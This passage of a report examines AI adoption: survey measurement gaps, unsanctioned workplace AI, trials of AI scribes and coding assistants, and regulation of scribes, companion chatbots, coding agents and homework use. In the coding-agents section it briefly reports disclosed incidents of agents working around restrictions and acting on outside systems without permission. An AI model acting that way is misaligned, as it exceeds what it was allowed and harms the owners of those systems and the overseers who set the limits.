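Most non-users don't expect to start using chatbots soon. About 21 percent of them thought it at least somewhat likely that they would within a year. If all of them did and nobody stopped, use would rise from 49 to about 60 percent of adults. Adding the 12 percent of non-users who were unsure would bring it to about two thirds, which is still below the lower ceiling of 75 percent in the growth curves above. The gap partly reflects age, since Pew included people over 64, of whom only about 23 percent use chatbots. Stated intentions are also unreliable. For example, many people who had no interest in a smartphone in 2007 own one now.

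### Why firm and worker surveys differ

At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the gap to firm size. The Census Bureau's figure gives a dental practice with four employees the same weight as a company with 40,000. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95 percent of all firms but employ 27 percent of workers. Those with 250 or more are under 1 percent of firms and employ 56 percent.

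A survey of firms and a survey of workers can give very different rates of AI adoption and both be right, even if no employee hides their AI use. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with 1,000. The large firm and 15 of the small ones adopt AI, so a survey of firms finds 16 percent adoption. But 1,150 of the 1,990 workers, or 58 percent, work at a firm that has adopted it. If seven in ten of those 1,150 workers use it, a survey of workers finds 40 percent adoption.

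A survey of executives that weights firms by employment gives even higher figures. In November 2025, 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used some form of AI, and 54 percent worked at firms that used language models.

The wording of a survey question also affects how much AI use it detects. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A manufacturer that used a chatbot only in its marketing department might have answered no. When the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the rate in manufacturing more than doubled. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that the European Union's survey asks about eight specific AI technologies, while the Census Bureau asks one general question and may miss some use as a result.

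A forecast that "AI adoption will pass 50 percent by the end of 2025" would have been right by the executives' survey and wrong by the other two. Even a forecast tied to one survey can go wrong if the survey's question changes.

### Unsanctioned use at work

Worker surveys could also show more AI use than firm surveys because some employees use AI without telling anyone. Allen thinks this is probably no longer a major cause, given how much adoption executives report. But an employer can know that staff use AI without knowing which tools they use or what information they enter.

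The largest survey of AI use at work covered 48,000 people around the world in 2025. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 58 percent of employees in it regularly used AI for work. Of these, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer, so some must have used both. Forty-four percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it. People who hide their use from a boss may also hide it from a survey, so the true figures could be higher.

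Companies that sell AI or security products publish similar numbers. A 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools to work. Microsoft sells employers an approved alternative, so it has a reason to publicise the problem. IBM, which sells security services, reported that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the organisations determined the cause of each breach.

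*From Frontier to Shadow AI* draws on interviews with leaders at 27 Australian organisations that supply water, energy or communications. All but one organisation reported unapproved AI use, and one interviewee put it at "close to 80 or 90%" of staff. These are managers' impressions rather than counts. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early, but a block on work computers doesn't rule out use on personal phones.

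Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up and write code. Some had uploaded engineering drawings, commercially confidential material, or code containing personal information. At one organisation, leak-detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees mostly described the harm so far as minor. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents, though managers might be slow to find out about them.

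Approved tools reduced unapproved use without ending it. At one organisation, staff were already used to ChatGPT before there was a policy, and many kept using it afterwards. Several interviewees preferred monitoring to blocking because they thought a ban would push people onto personal devices, which the employer could not monitor. Employers had earlier had similar trouble restricting unapproved cloud services.

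Sometimes staff didn't have to bypass any controls, because software suppliers had switched on AI features in programs that the organisations had approved before those features existed. Staff began trying the features before anyone had assessed the risk.

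## Trials that compare believed and measured benefits

Surveys can show how many people use AI, but not whether it helps them as much as they think. In Rogers' theory, relative advantage depends on perception, so a tool that people wrongly think is useful can spread as fast as one that works. If people mostly judged benefits correctly, a forecaster could use early trials to predict adoption. AI note-taking for doctors and AI coding assistants are good tests of whether they do, because both have spread widely and researchers have measured their effects on users.

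### Minutes saved by AI scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that scribes were already in use at thousands of facilities when the results of UCLA's randomised trial came out. Most early buyers therefore can't have relied on evidence from randomised trials.

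That trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to a control group that wrote notes as usual. It lasted two months and covered about 72,000 visits. Computer logs measured the time physicians spent writing notes, and surveys measured how they felt. Every row of the table except the last shows a change compared with the control group.

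| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% | −9.5% |
| Burnout and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |

Nabla saved a modest amount of time, while the result for DAX could easily have been due to chance. Yet physicians with DAX reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla, and they used their scribe slightly more often. The relief seems to have come from something other than the time saved. Expectations may also account for part of it, since everyone knew who had a scribe.

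The time savings are averages over all visits, though physicians used the scribe in about a third of them. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, note-writing time in them fell by about a third.

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied more clinicians but did not randomise them. They compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic centres. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system (about 3 percent) and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (about 10 percent). Total time in the record system fell by less than documentation time, perhaps because clinicians used some of the savings to check notes or answer patients' messages. Adopters' work outside scheduled hours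 did not change significantly.

Adopters also delivered an estimated 0.49 more visits a week than they would have without a scribe, based on the comparison with non-adopters. In the unadjusted figures, weekly visits fell in both groups, but by less among adopters (from 28.2 to 26.8) than among non-adopters (from 26.3 to 24.5).

At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes in the two groups, as Adler-Milstein and Jha did for hospitals. This comparison can't isolate the scribe's effect if, for example, clinicians tended to ask for a scribe in the same month that they resolved to write shorter notes.

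### Burnout before and after

The most striking results on burnout come from a study without a control group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, volunteers in six health systems answered a survey before and after 30 days of using an AI scribe made by Abridge. The share with burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent.

Some of this fall might have happened anyway. Clinicians are more likely to volunteer when paperwork is at its worst, and a very bad month tends to be followed by a better one. Volunteers who wanted to keep the scribe also had a reason to give it a good review.

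A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate how much note-writing time a digital scribe saves. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, a drop of 0.5 minutes. Physicians without a scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, and subtracting their 0.3-minute improvement leaves a saving of 0.2 minutes per visit.

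Randomised trials make it likely that some of the relief is real. Besides the UCLA trial, Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using a tool on randomly chosen dates and those still waiting serve as the control. Scribes reduced work exhaustion and cut documentation time by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Professional fulfilment rose, but not significantly.

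Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, the research team says the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Physicians' comments in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* suggest another possible factor. One was glad to be able to talk with patients without having to attend to the computer, a benefit that time logs don't measure. Another found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

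### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The best-known comparison of believed and measured benefits for coding assistants is a trial from early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for nearly every task.

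The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The trial was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, predicting savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

These developers misjudged how much AI would help them, but they weren't bad at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about .6, whether or not they could use AI. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

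After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that METR had given most of them. A forecaster who relied on the measured slowdown would have expected them to stop. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted slower work in exchange for easier work. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference.

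The slowdown no longer applies, because coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall time saving at 6 percent, and at 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests developers' expectations had become at least somewhat informative.

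METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

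This reluctance is more useful for forecasting adoption than the 4 or 18 percent figures. People who turn down $50 an hour to avoid working without a tool are unlikely to give it up soon. Their reluctance also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse for regulators, because widespread use made the evidence harder to collect. A regulator who wants a randomised trial of an AI use should probably start it while people are still willing to be in the control group.

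### Counting code instead of hours

Experiments inside companies gave a much more favourable result than METR's first trial. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes randomised experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, in which those given an AI assistant were 26 percent more productive on average. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain.

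*Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that the 26 percent gain and the 19 percent slowdown measure different things. The company experiments counted pull requests (code changes submitted for review), while METR timed tasks developers had defined beforehand. A developer who splits one change into three pull requests triples the count without doing any more work. But timing a fixed list of tasks misses useful work that a developer would never have attempted without AI. The participants also differed, since METR chose people who knew their own code extremely well and so had less to gain from help.

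A newer study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), covers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which Microsoft offered its engineers in early 2026. These command-line agents can carry out a series of programming steps by themselves. The researchers estimate that adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted throughout the four months studied. Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so part of the estimated gain could come from differences between adopters and other engineers. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

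This study is especially useful because it covers both adoption and benefit. The best predictor of whether engineers tried Copilot CLI was how many of their colleagues already had. An engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it recently than if none had. This fits Rogers's theory, although colleagues may also adopt together because they work on similar problems.

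Measured benefit was a poorer guide to who would adopt, since the engineers with the most to gain do not seem to have been the quickest to start. Junior engineers had 13 to 14 percent lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level ones, yet among engineers who used either agent, the more junior ones had larger gains in merged pull requests. The juniors who tried the agents may have been unusually able, however, so juniors who didn't try them might have gained less.

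### Why the gap persists

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found that positive effects were more common in developers' perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. The papers used 187 different measures between them, so the review could not quantify the gap.

People may overestimate the benefit because they think about speed when the question is about value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, and correctly report a huge gain in speed. But if the dashboard wasn't worth two days' work, the gain in value is much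 smaller.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked at public work by two of the seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

AI can also make work less taxing, a real benefit that has little to do with output. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a developer describes boring mechanical tasks such as updating tests as "10x less effort" with AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that 51 percent of technical users of coding agents felt less mental strain because of them, but 31 percent felt more. Many complained about output that looked plausible but was wrong.

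Users may also recognise a drawback and accept it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, and compared an agent that edited their code directly with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Students with the agent did better on the first task but much worse on questions about how their own code worked. They reported understanding their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, so publicising this drawback might do little to slow adoption. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, but a better model wouldn't necessarily make students read the code.

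### Using trials in a forecast

A forecaster should ask potential users which parts of their work they would most like to get rid of, as well as how much time a tool saves. Suppose one AI tool saves nurses ten minutes a day on forms and another saves ten minutes a day of talking to patients. The two would score equally in a trial that measured only time, but nurses who dislike forms and enjoy the conversations would want the first much more.

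Measured benefit probably matters more when somebody other than the user pays. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brings in about $167 a month in extra visit revenue per clinician. A hospital that pays more than that for each scribe has to decide whether less exhausted doctors are worth the difference. Employers can also overrule their staff's preferences. Shortly after the period that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI had shown the larger gain in pull requests, but Microsoft also had a commercial reason to prefer its own product.

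A trial that gives people a tool can't show how quickly hospitals would have bought it, but it can give an early indication of how heavily people will use it. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, 577 of the 1,357 adopters whose use was known had the scribe write at least half of their notes. A forecast based on how many people had access would have greatly overstated how much doctors relied on the scribe.

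Trials are also usually too small to detect rare harms. UCLA's physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event and occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. If a scribe's mistake seriously injured one patient in every 50,000 visits, a trial this size would include no such injury about three times in four. Over ten million visits, the same error rate would injure about 200 people.

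## AI uses that spread before specific rules

Trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so it matters whether anyone has a duty to look for them once a tool is widely used. AI scribes, companion chatbots, coding agents and AI help with schoolwork all became common while few or no rules dealt with them specifically. Older law covered some much better than others.

### AI note-taking in medicine

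Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, released the scribe DAX Copilot in September 2023. Its earlier product relied on people to finish each note, which could take hours, while DAX Copilot produced a draft in seconds. The new scribe suited doctors on nearly every attribute. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an estimate that clinicians spend almost two hours on documentation for every hour with patients, so the relative advantage was obvious. A doctor only had to start a recording and talk, and a hospital could try the scribe with ten volunteers before paying for a thousand users.

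Electronic records did badly on most of these points in 2008. In KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls that they turned doctors into "very grumpy, overworked data scribes". But ratings of AI scribes made today deserve less weight than ones made in 2023, because today's raters already know that the scribes spread.

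Doctors can't easily connect a scribe to a hospital's records without permission, but the managers who had to give it were looking for ways to retain doctors. The FDA might have been stricter, but in 2016 Congress removed software for administrative support from the definition of a medical device, according to FDA slides. The agency has signalled that some documentation software counts as administrative support. The law firm Covington (2026) considers it unclear how the FDA views the full range of these tools.

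By June 2025, less than two years after DAX Copilot's release, 1,744 of the 2,784 American hospitals using Epic's records system had adopted an AI scribe, or 62.6 percent. This count, from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption*, is generous because it includes every hospital in a health system that had adopted a scribe or was still installing one, even if only one clinic was using it. It also leaves out the 3,777 hospitals without Epic. If none of those had a scribe, the national share was 27 percent. KFF Health News reports an estimate, from around the start of 2026, that a third of providers had access to one.

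After adjusting for other differences, adoption was 73 percent in the busiest quarter of hospitals and 62 percent in the least busy, as one would expect if relative advantage drove adoption. Adoption varied more by ownership, with adjusted rates of 70 percent for non-profit hospitals, 45 percent for government ones and 29 percent for for-profit ones. For-profit hospitals may be less willing to pay for scribes that make doctors happier but bring in little extra revenue.

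JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws* identifies Rhode Island as the first state with a law specifically on ambient scribes. Providers there must check the scribe's notes for accuracy, tell patients about the scribe and let them opt out. Louisiana's law has applied since 1 August 2026. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*, the original bill required the patient's consent, but the final version only requires clinicians to disclose the recording aloud before it starts. A licensing board can discipline clinicians who don't, though it is unclear whether boards will audit anyone or wait for complaints. A Maine law of April 2026 requires consent to AI recording, but only in mental health care (Holland & Knight, 2026).

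Wrong notes are harder to deal with than secret recordings. Kaiser Permanente, which provides a scribe to more than 25,000 of its staff, told KFF Health News that invented content is "quite rare". But a note may record a plan to refer the patient to a neurologist when the doctor never mentioned one. Rhode Island relies on the doctor to catch such errors. Wachter doubts that doctors will, because "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time".

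The FDA is still gathering opinions on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 and received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open which tools count as devices. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow. The AMA, which represents American doctors, wants the level of oversight to depend on risk.

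Australia's regulator, the TGA, got further with existing law. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA reviewed the 12 most widely used scribes and concluded that eight had functions that probably made them medical devices. Many had started as transcription tools, and their makers had then added features that suggest diagnoses or treatments. A hospital that bought a transcription tool could therefore have an unapproved diagnostic aid after a few updates. In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), a TGA official announces action against suppliers that had skipped device approval and says the agency plans no new legislation.

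Britain regulates the same products in yet another way. Its device regulator, the MHRA, judges products by the purpose the manufacturer states, and it exempts tools that only record or transcribe. The RCP, a professional body for physicians, objects that similar products could be regulated differently because of how companies market them. NHS England, however, had already required suppliers on its list of scribes to hold the lowest class of device accreditation, according to an NHS notice of October 2025.

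American patients have had to rely on older laws. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a San Diego patient who claims that a clinic recorded his July 2025 appointment without his consent, and that he found out by reading his notes. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* describes a second proposed class action, from April 2026. Paubox reports that this suit cites state and federal wiretapping laws, among other grounds, and that Sutter rolled out the tool in March 2024, about two years before the suit. Complying takes little effort, since CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) advises Californian doctors that verbal consent is enough if they note it in the record.

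AI scribes are somewhat entrenched. KFF Health News reports that many people in the field expect clinicians to treat a scribe as a minimum requirement when choosing an employer. One doctor now says her examination findings aloud so the scribe can record them. But doctors can still write notes themselves, and those in UCLA's trial did so in about two thirds of visits. Three products account for more than 80 percent of scribe installations at Epic hospitals, so a regulator that wanted changes would have to deal with only a few suppliers.

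### Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, a companion app, appeared in 2017, and Character.AI, where users chat with invented or famous characters, followed in September 2022. Both were free to try and as easy to use as texting. Observability was low because people use companion chatbots in private and some find it embarrassing. The relative advantage was large for someone lonely late at night but doubtful for someone with friends to call. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that only a minority would use them.

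Such a forecast would have missed that people didn't need a companion app to use AI for companionship. A student who already used ChatGPT for essays could tell it about a break-up without installing anything. At work, experience with AI on one task carries over to the next, and something similar probably happened with companionship.

No adult needs permission to use a chatbot. Children may need a parent's, but for years companies mostly let users state their own age.

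Estimates of AI companion use range from 4 to 52 percent, mainly because surveys count different things. The lowest comes from Pew's February 2026 survey and the highest from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counted adults who had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports a RAND survey about advice. eMarketer's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* and 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) report two studies involving Gallup.

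| Survey | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Using AI companions at least a few times a month | 52% |
| RAND, November 2025 | American adolescents and young adults | Asking for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Pew, February 2026 | American adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | American adults who use the internet | Social, emotional or personal use | 27% |
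| Gallup and partners, 2026 | Americans aged 18–28 | Having used AI as a friend | 23% |
| Gallup, 2026 | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Having used AI as a companion | 33% |

The Elon figure is much closer to Pew's when it includes only adults who consider AI a friend. They make up 31 percent of the adults in that figure, or about 8 percent of adults who use the internet, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Companion use is about as common among people aged 30 to 49 (38 percent) as among those under 30 (36 percent), according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI Companion Poll* (2026).

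Only the RAND survey shows a trend, with the share rising from 13 to 19 percent during 2025. In Gallup's 16-country study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to try it. The same study found that 68 percent had asked AI for advice. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

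Italy acted early against the app Replika, using general law. In February 2023, eight weeks before its order against ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that the app had no real age check and could harm children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

The first American law written for companion chatbots in general took effect in New York on 5 November 2025. Operators must keep reminding users that they are not talking to a person, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law has applied since January 2026 and imposes similar duties, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York's law covers chatbots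 designed to simulate a lasting relationship, while California's covers those capable of meeting a user's social needs. California's wording covers general-purpose chatbots more easily, which matters if many people use them for companionship.

Families went to court before either law applied. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. That November, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, a step neither state's law required. In January 2026, it agreed to settle the case.

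Federal agencies have mostly asked questions about AI chatbots. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The next month, two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions. An FDA advisory committee met in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, as MedTech Dive notes, but the FDA's revised guidance on decision support did not cover health chatbots for consumers.

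Some users depend on companion chatbots more than society as a whole does. When Luka removed erotic role-play from its Replika chatbot in February 2023, many users described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. Luka restored the feature for existing customers the next month. A regulator who orders a sudden change to a companion chatbot could therefore harm the people the order is meant to protect. Applying the rule only to new accounts or giving long notice would avoid this.

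### Coding agents

Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI and GitHub released agents in May. Adopting one was a small step for developers who already used AI. The agents worked with their existing code and tools, and unwanted changes were easy to undo. The main doubt was about relative advantage, since experienced developers in METR's early trial took longer with AI than without it.

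Many employers restrict where staff may send the company's code, but a developer can get around this by using a personal AI account. Most professional teams require a colleague to approve each change before it goes into the product. This review checks the code rather than the AI tool used to write it, so it does little to slow adoption.

In the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, the share using AI tools was 44 percent in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and about 79 percent in 2025. A logistic growth curve through the first two figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, gives 77 percent for 2025, close to the survey's figure, and passes 50 percent around September 2023. Agents had spread less by mid-2025, when 31 percent of developers used them and 38 percent had no plans to. Microsoft said that summer that 90 percent of the Fortune 100 used its GitHub Copilot, but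 a company counts as a user even if only one team uses it.

Neither the United States nor the EU has a binding rule written specifically for coding agents, but some volunteer projects have already set their own limits on AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, which maintains a version of Linux, banned them in April 2024, and the operating system NetBSD restricted them a month later. These policies depend largely on contributors' honesty, because reviewers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code.

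When AI-written code fails, responsibility usually falls on whoever ships it. Suppliers of coding tools tell customers to check the output, and software licences commonly limit what a buyer can claim. Developers have no equivalent of a medical board. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. In the EU, a new directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, for injuries and certain other damage caused by defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

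Security rules also apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of connected products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of their other duties start in December 2027. The card industry's security standard requires companies to review custom payment software before release. If the review is manual, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. It is unclear whether a developer who prompted an agent to write the code counts as its author or may review it.

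Existing laws fit less well when an agent does damage while working. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which agents had worked around restrictions or acted on outside computer systems without permission. Computer crime laws generally punish people who intend to break in. A company whose agent breaks in while carrying out a routine instruction may not have intended it, so prosecutors and courts would have to work out how those laws apply.

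Coding agents are probably the most entrenched of the four uses, given how reluctant developers in METR's second trial were to work without AI. If a firm gives up its agent, the code also remains, and staff may have to maintain programs that none of them wrote. Limiting what agents may access would be much easier than banning them, since firms already control what their employees can access.

### Schoolwork

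ChatGPT was well suited to homework when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It was free, took seconds to learn and could answer most of the questions teachers set. Students could see it working for their classmates, while teachers often couldn't tell that anyone had used it.

Schools tried to create an approval step and mostly failed. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, then lifted the block four months later. The block never covered students' own phones or the home computers they use for homework.

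Pew found that 13 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024. A RAND survey that also covered college students and other AI tools found that 48 percent used AI for homework in May 2025 and 62 percent in December, according to MeriTalk SLG. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that most of that growth came from middle and high schools. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) gives a higher figure. A survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found that about 60 percent of American teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year.

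Counts of students who use AI don't distinguish a student who checks one answer from one who hands in a whole AI-written essay. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports on 665 teenagers who use AI for schoolwork. A quarter had used an AI answer unchanged, and 31 percent had rewritten one to sound like themselves. More had used AI to get started (45 percent) or to check their own work (43 percent). Only one teenager in ten turned to AI first when stuck.

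Worry about AI's effects hasn't reduced students' use of it. MeriTalk SLG reports that 67 percent of students in the RAND survey thought AI was harming critical thinking, up more than ten percentage points in ten months. Use grew strongly over roughly the same period. Each student may reasonably think that being the only one to give up AI would mean more work and no better grade.

Principals report school AI rules more often than students do. In RAND's surveys, 45 percent of principals reported a policy or guidance on AI in spring 2025, while about one in three middle and high school students later reported a schoolwide AI rule for homework, according to K-12 Dive. College Board reports that nearly 40 percent of high schools ban generative AI outright, 13 percent encourage it in all classes and one in five allow it with no formal policy. Nearly half leave decisions to teachers or departments,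 so rules may differ from class to class. Teenagers gave Common Sense Media a similar account, and Education Week (2026) reports that unclear policies have left teachers unsure how to handle misuse.

State legislatures have required schools to have an AI policy without specifying what it should be, so a district could comply by banning AI or by encouraging it. Tennessee introduced its requirement in 2024, in time for the next school year, and Ohio gave its districts until July 2026.

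Existing rules on cheating cover more than these figures suggest. In 2024 the parents of a student in Hingham, Massachusetts, sued after the school punished him for using AI on a history project. They pointed out that the handbook didn't mention AI. A federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade, because the school had told students not to pass off AI-generated text as their own work and had reasonably found that he did. The project cited books that don't exist, which made the case easier than most. A teacher with only a suspicion and a detection program would have much more trouble proving cheating.

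AI use in the classroom is easy to reverse. Universities have gone back to handwritten exams, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of exam booklets at the University of California, Berkeley had risen 80 percent in two years. Schools have about as much control over chatbots at home as over television. They could stop grading homework, but would lose much of what long essays and projects teach.

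### Dates and lags

The table sets the adoption threshold at half of the relevant group. The adoption figures are national or limited to hospitals that use Epic, but the rules come from individual states, so the lag continues in states that have no rule.

| Use | When it passed half | Early specific rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribes, Epic hospitals | By June 2025 | August 2026 (Louisiana) | At least 13 months |
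| Companion chatbots, teenagers | By spring 2025 | November 2025 (New York) | At least 5 months |
| Companion chatbots, adults | Not yet (27% in May 2026) | November 2025 (New York) | None |
| AI coding tools, developers | About September 2023 | None | Over three years so far |
| AI for homework, students | About June 2025 | 2024 (Tennessee) | None |
| AI for homework, students | About June 2025 | July 2026 (Ohio) | About a year |

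These lags are shorter than the decade or more that rules on phones in class and location data took. Legislators may have become quicker, but the new laws also require less, such as a sentence from the doctor in Louisiana or a document from the district in Tennessee. A forecaster who predicted only the dates would still have known little about how much the rules would change.

The attributes would have been most useful for forecasting the spread of scribes and coding tools. Both removed work that people disliked and fitted into what they already did. Adoption of scribes was also highest in the busiest hospitals, which is slightly better evidence than total adoption because it compares places where the advantage was larger with places where it was smaller. Recording laws, medical privacy law and malpractice suits already applied to scribes, and the TGA found that device law covered most of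 the leading products, so "no oversight" is an overstatement. But nobody in the United States has a duty to count scribes' errors across hospitals.

For coding tools, general law covers the finished product fairly well but covers the agent's behaviour while making it poorly. Much of a three-year lag with no specific rule may be harmless if makers are responsible for insecure software anyway. What agents may do on other people's systems deserves more attention.

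The missing approval step explains more in the cases of AI companions and homework. Nearly 40 percent of high schools ban generative AI, yet surveys find that most students use it. Many students are probably ignoring a ban or don't know about it. An attribute score can't show this because it measures how much people want to use something, not whether anyone can stop them. General rules on cheating are adequate in principle for homework but hard to enforce, so oversight is weaker than a list of policies would suggest.

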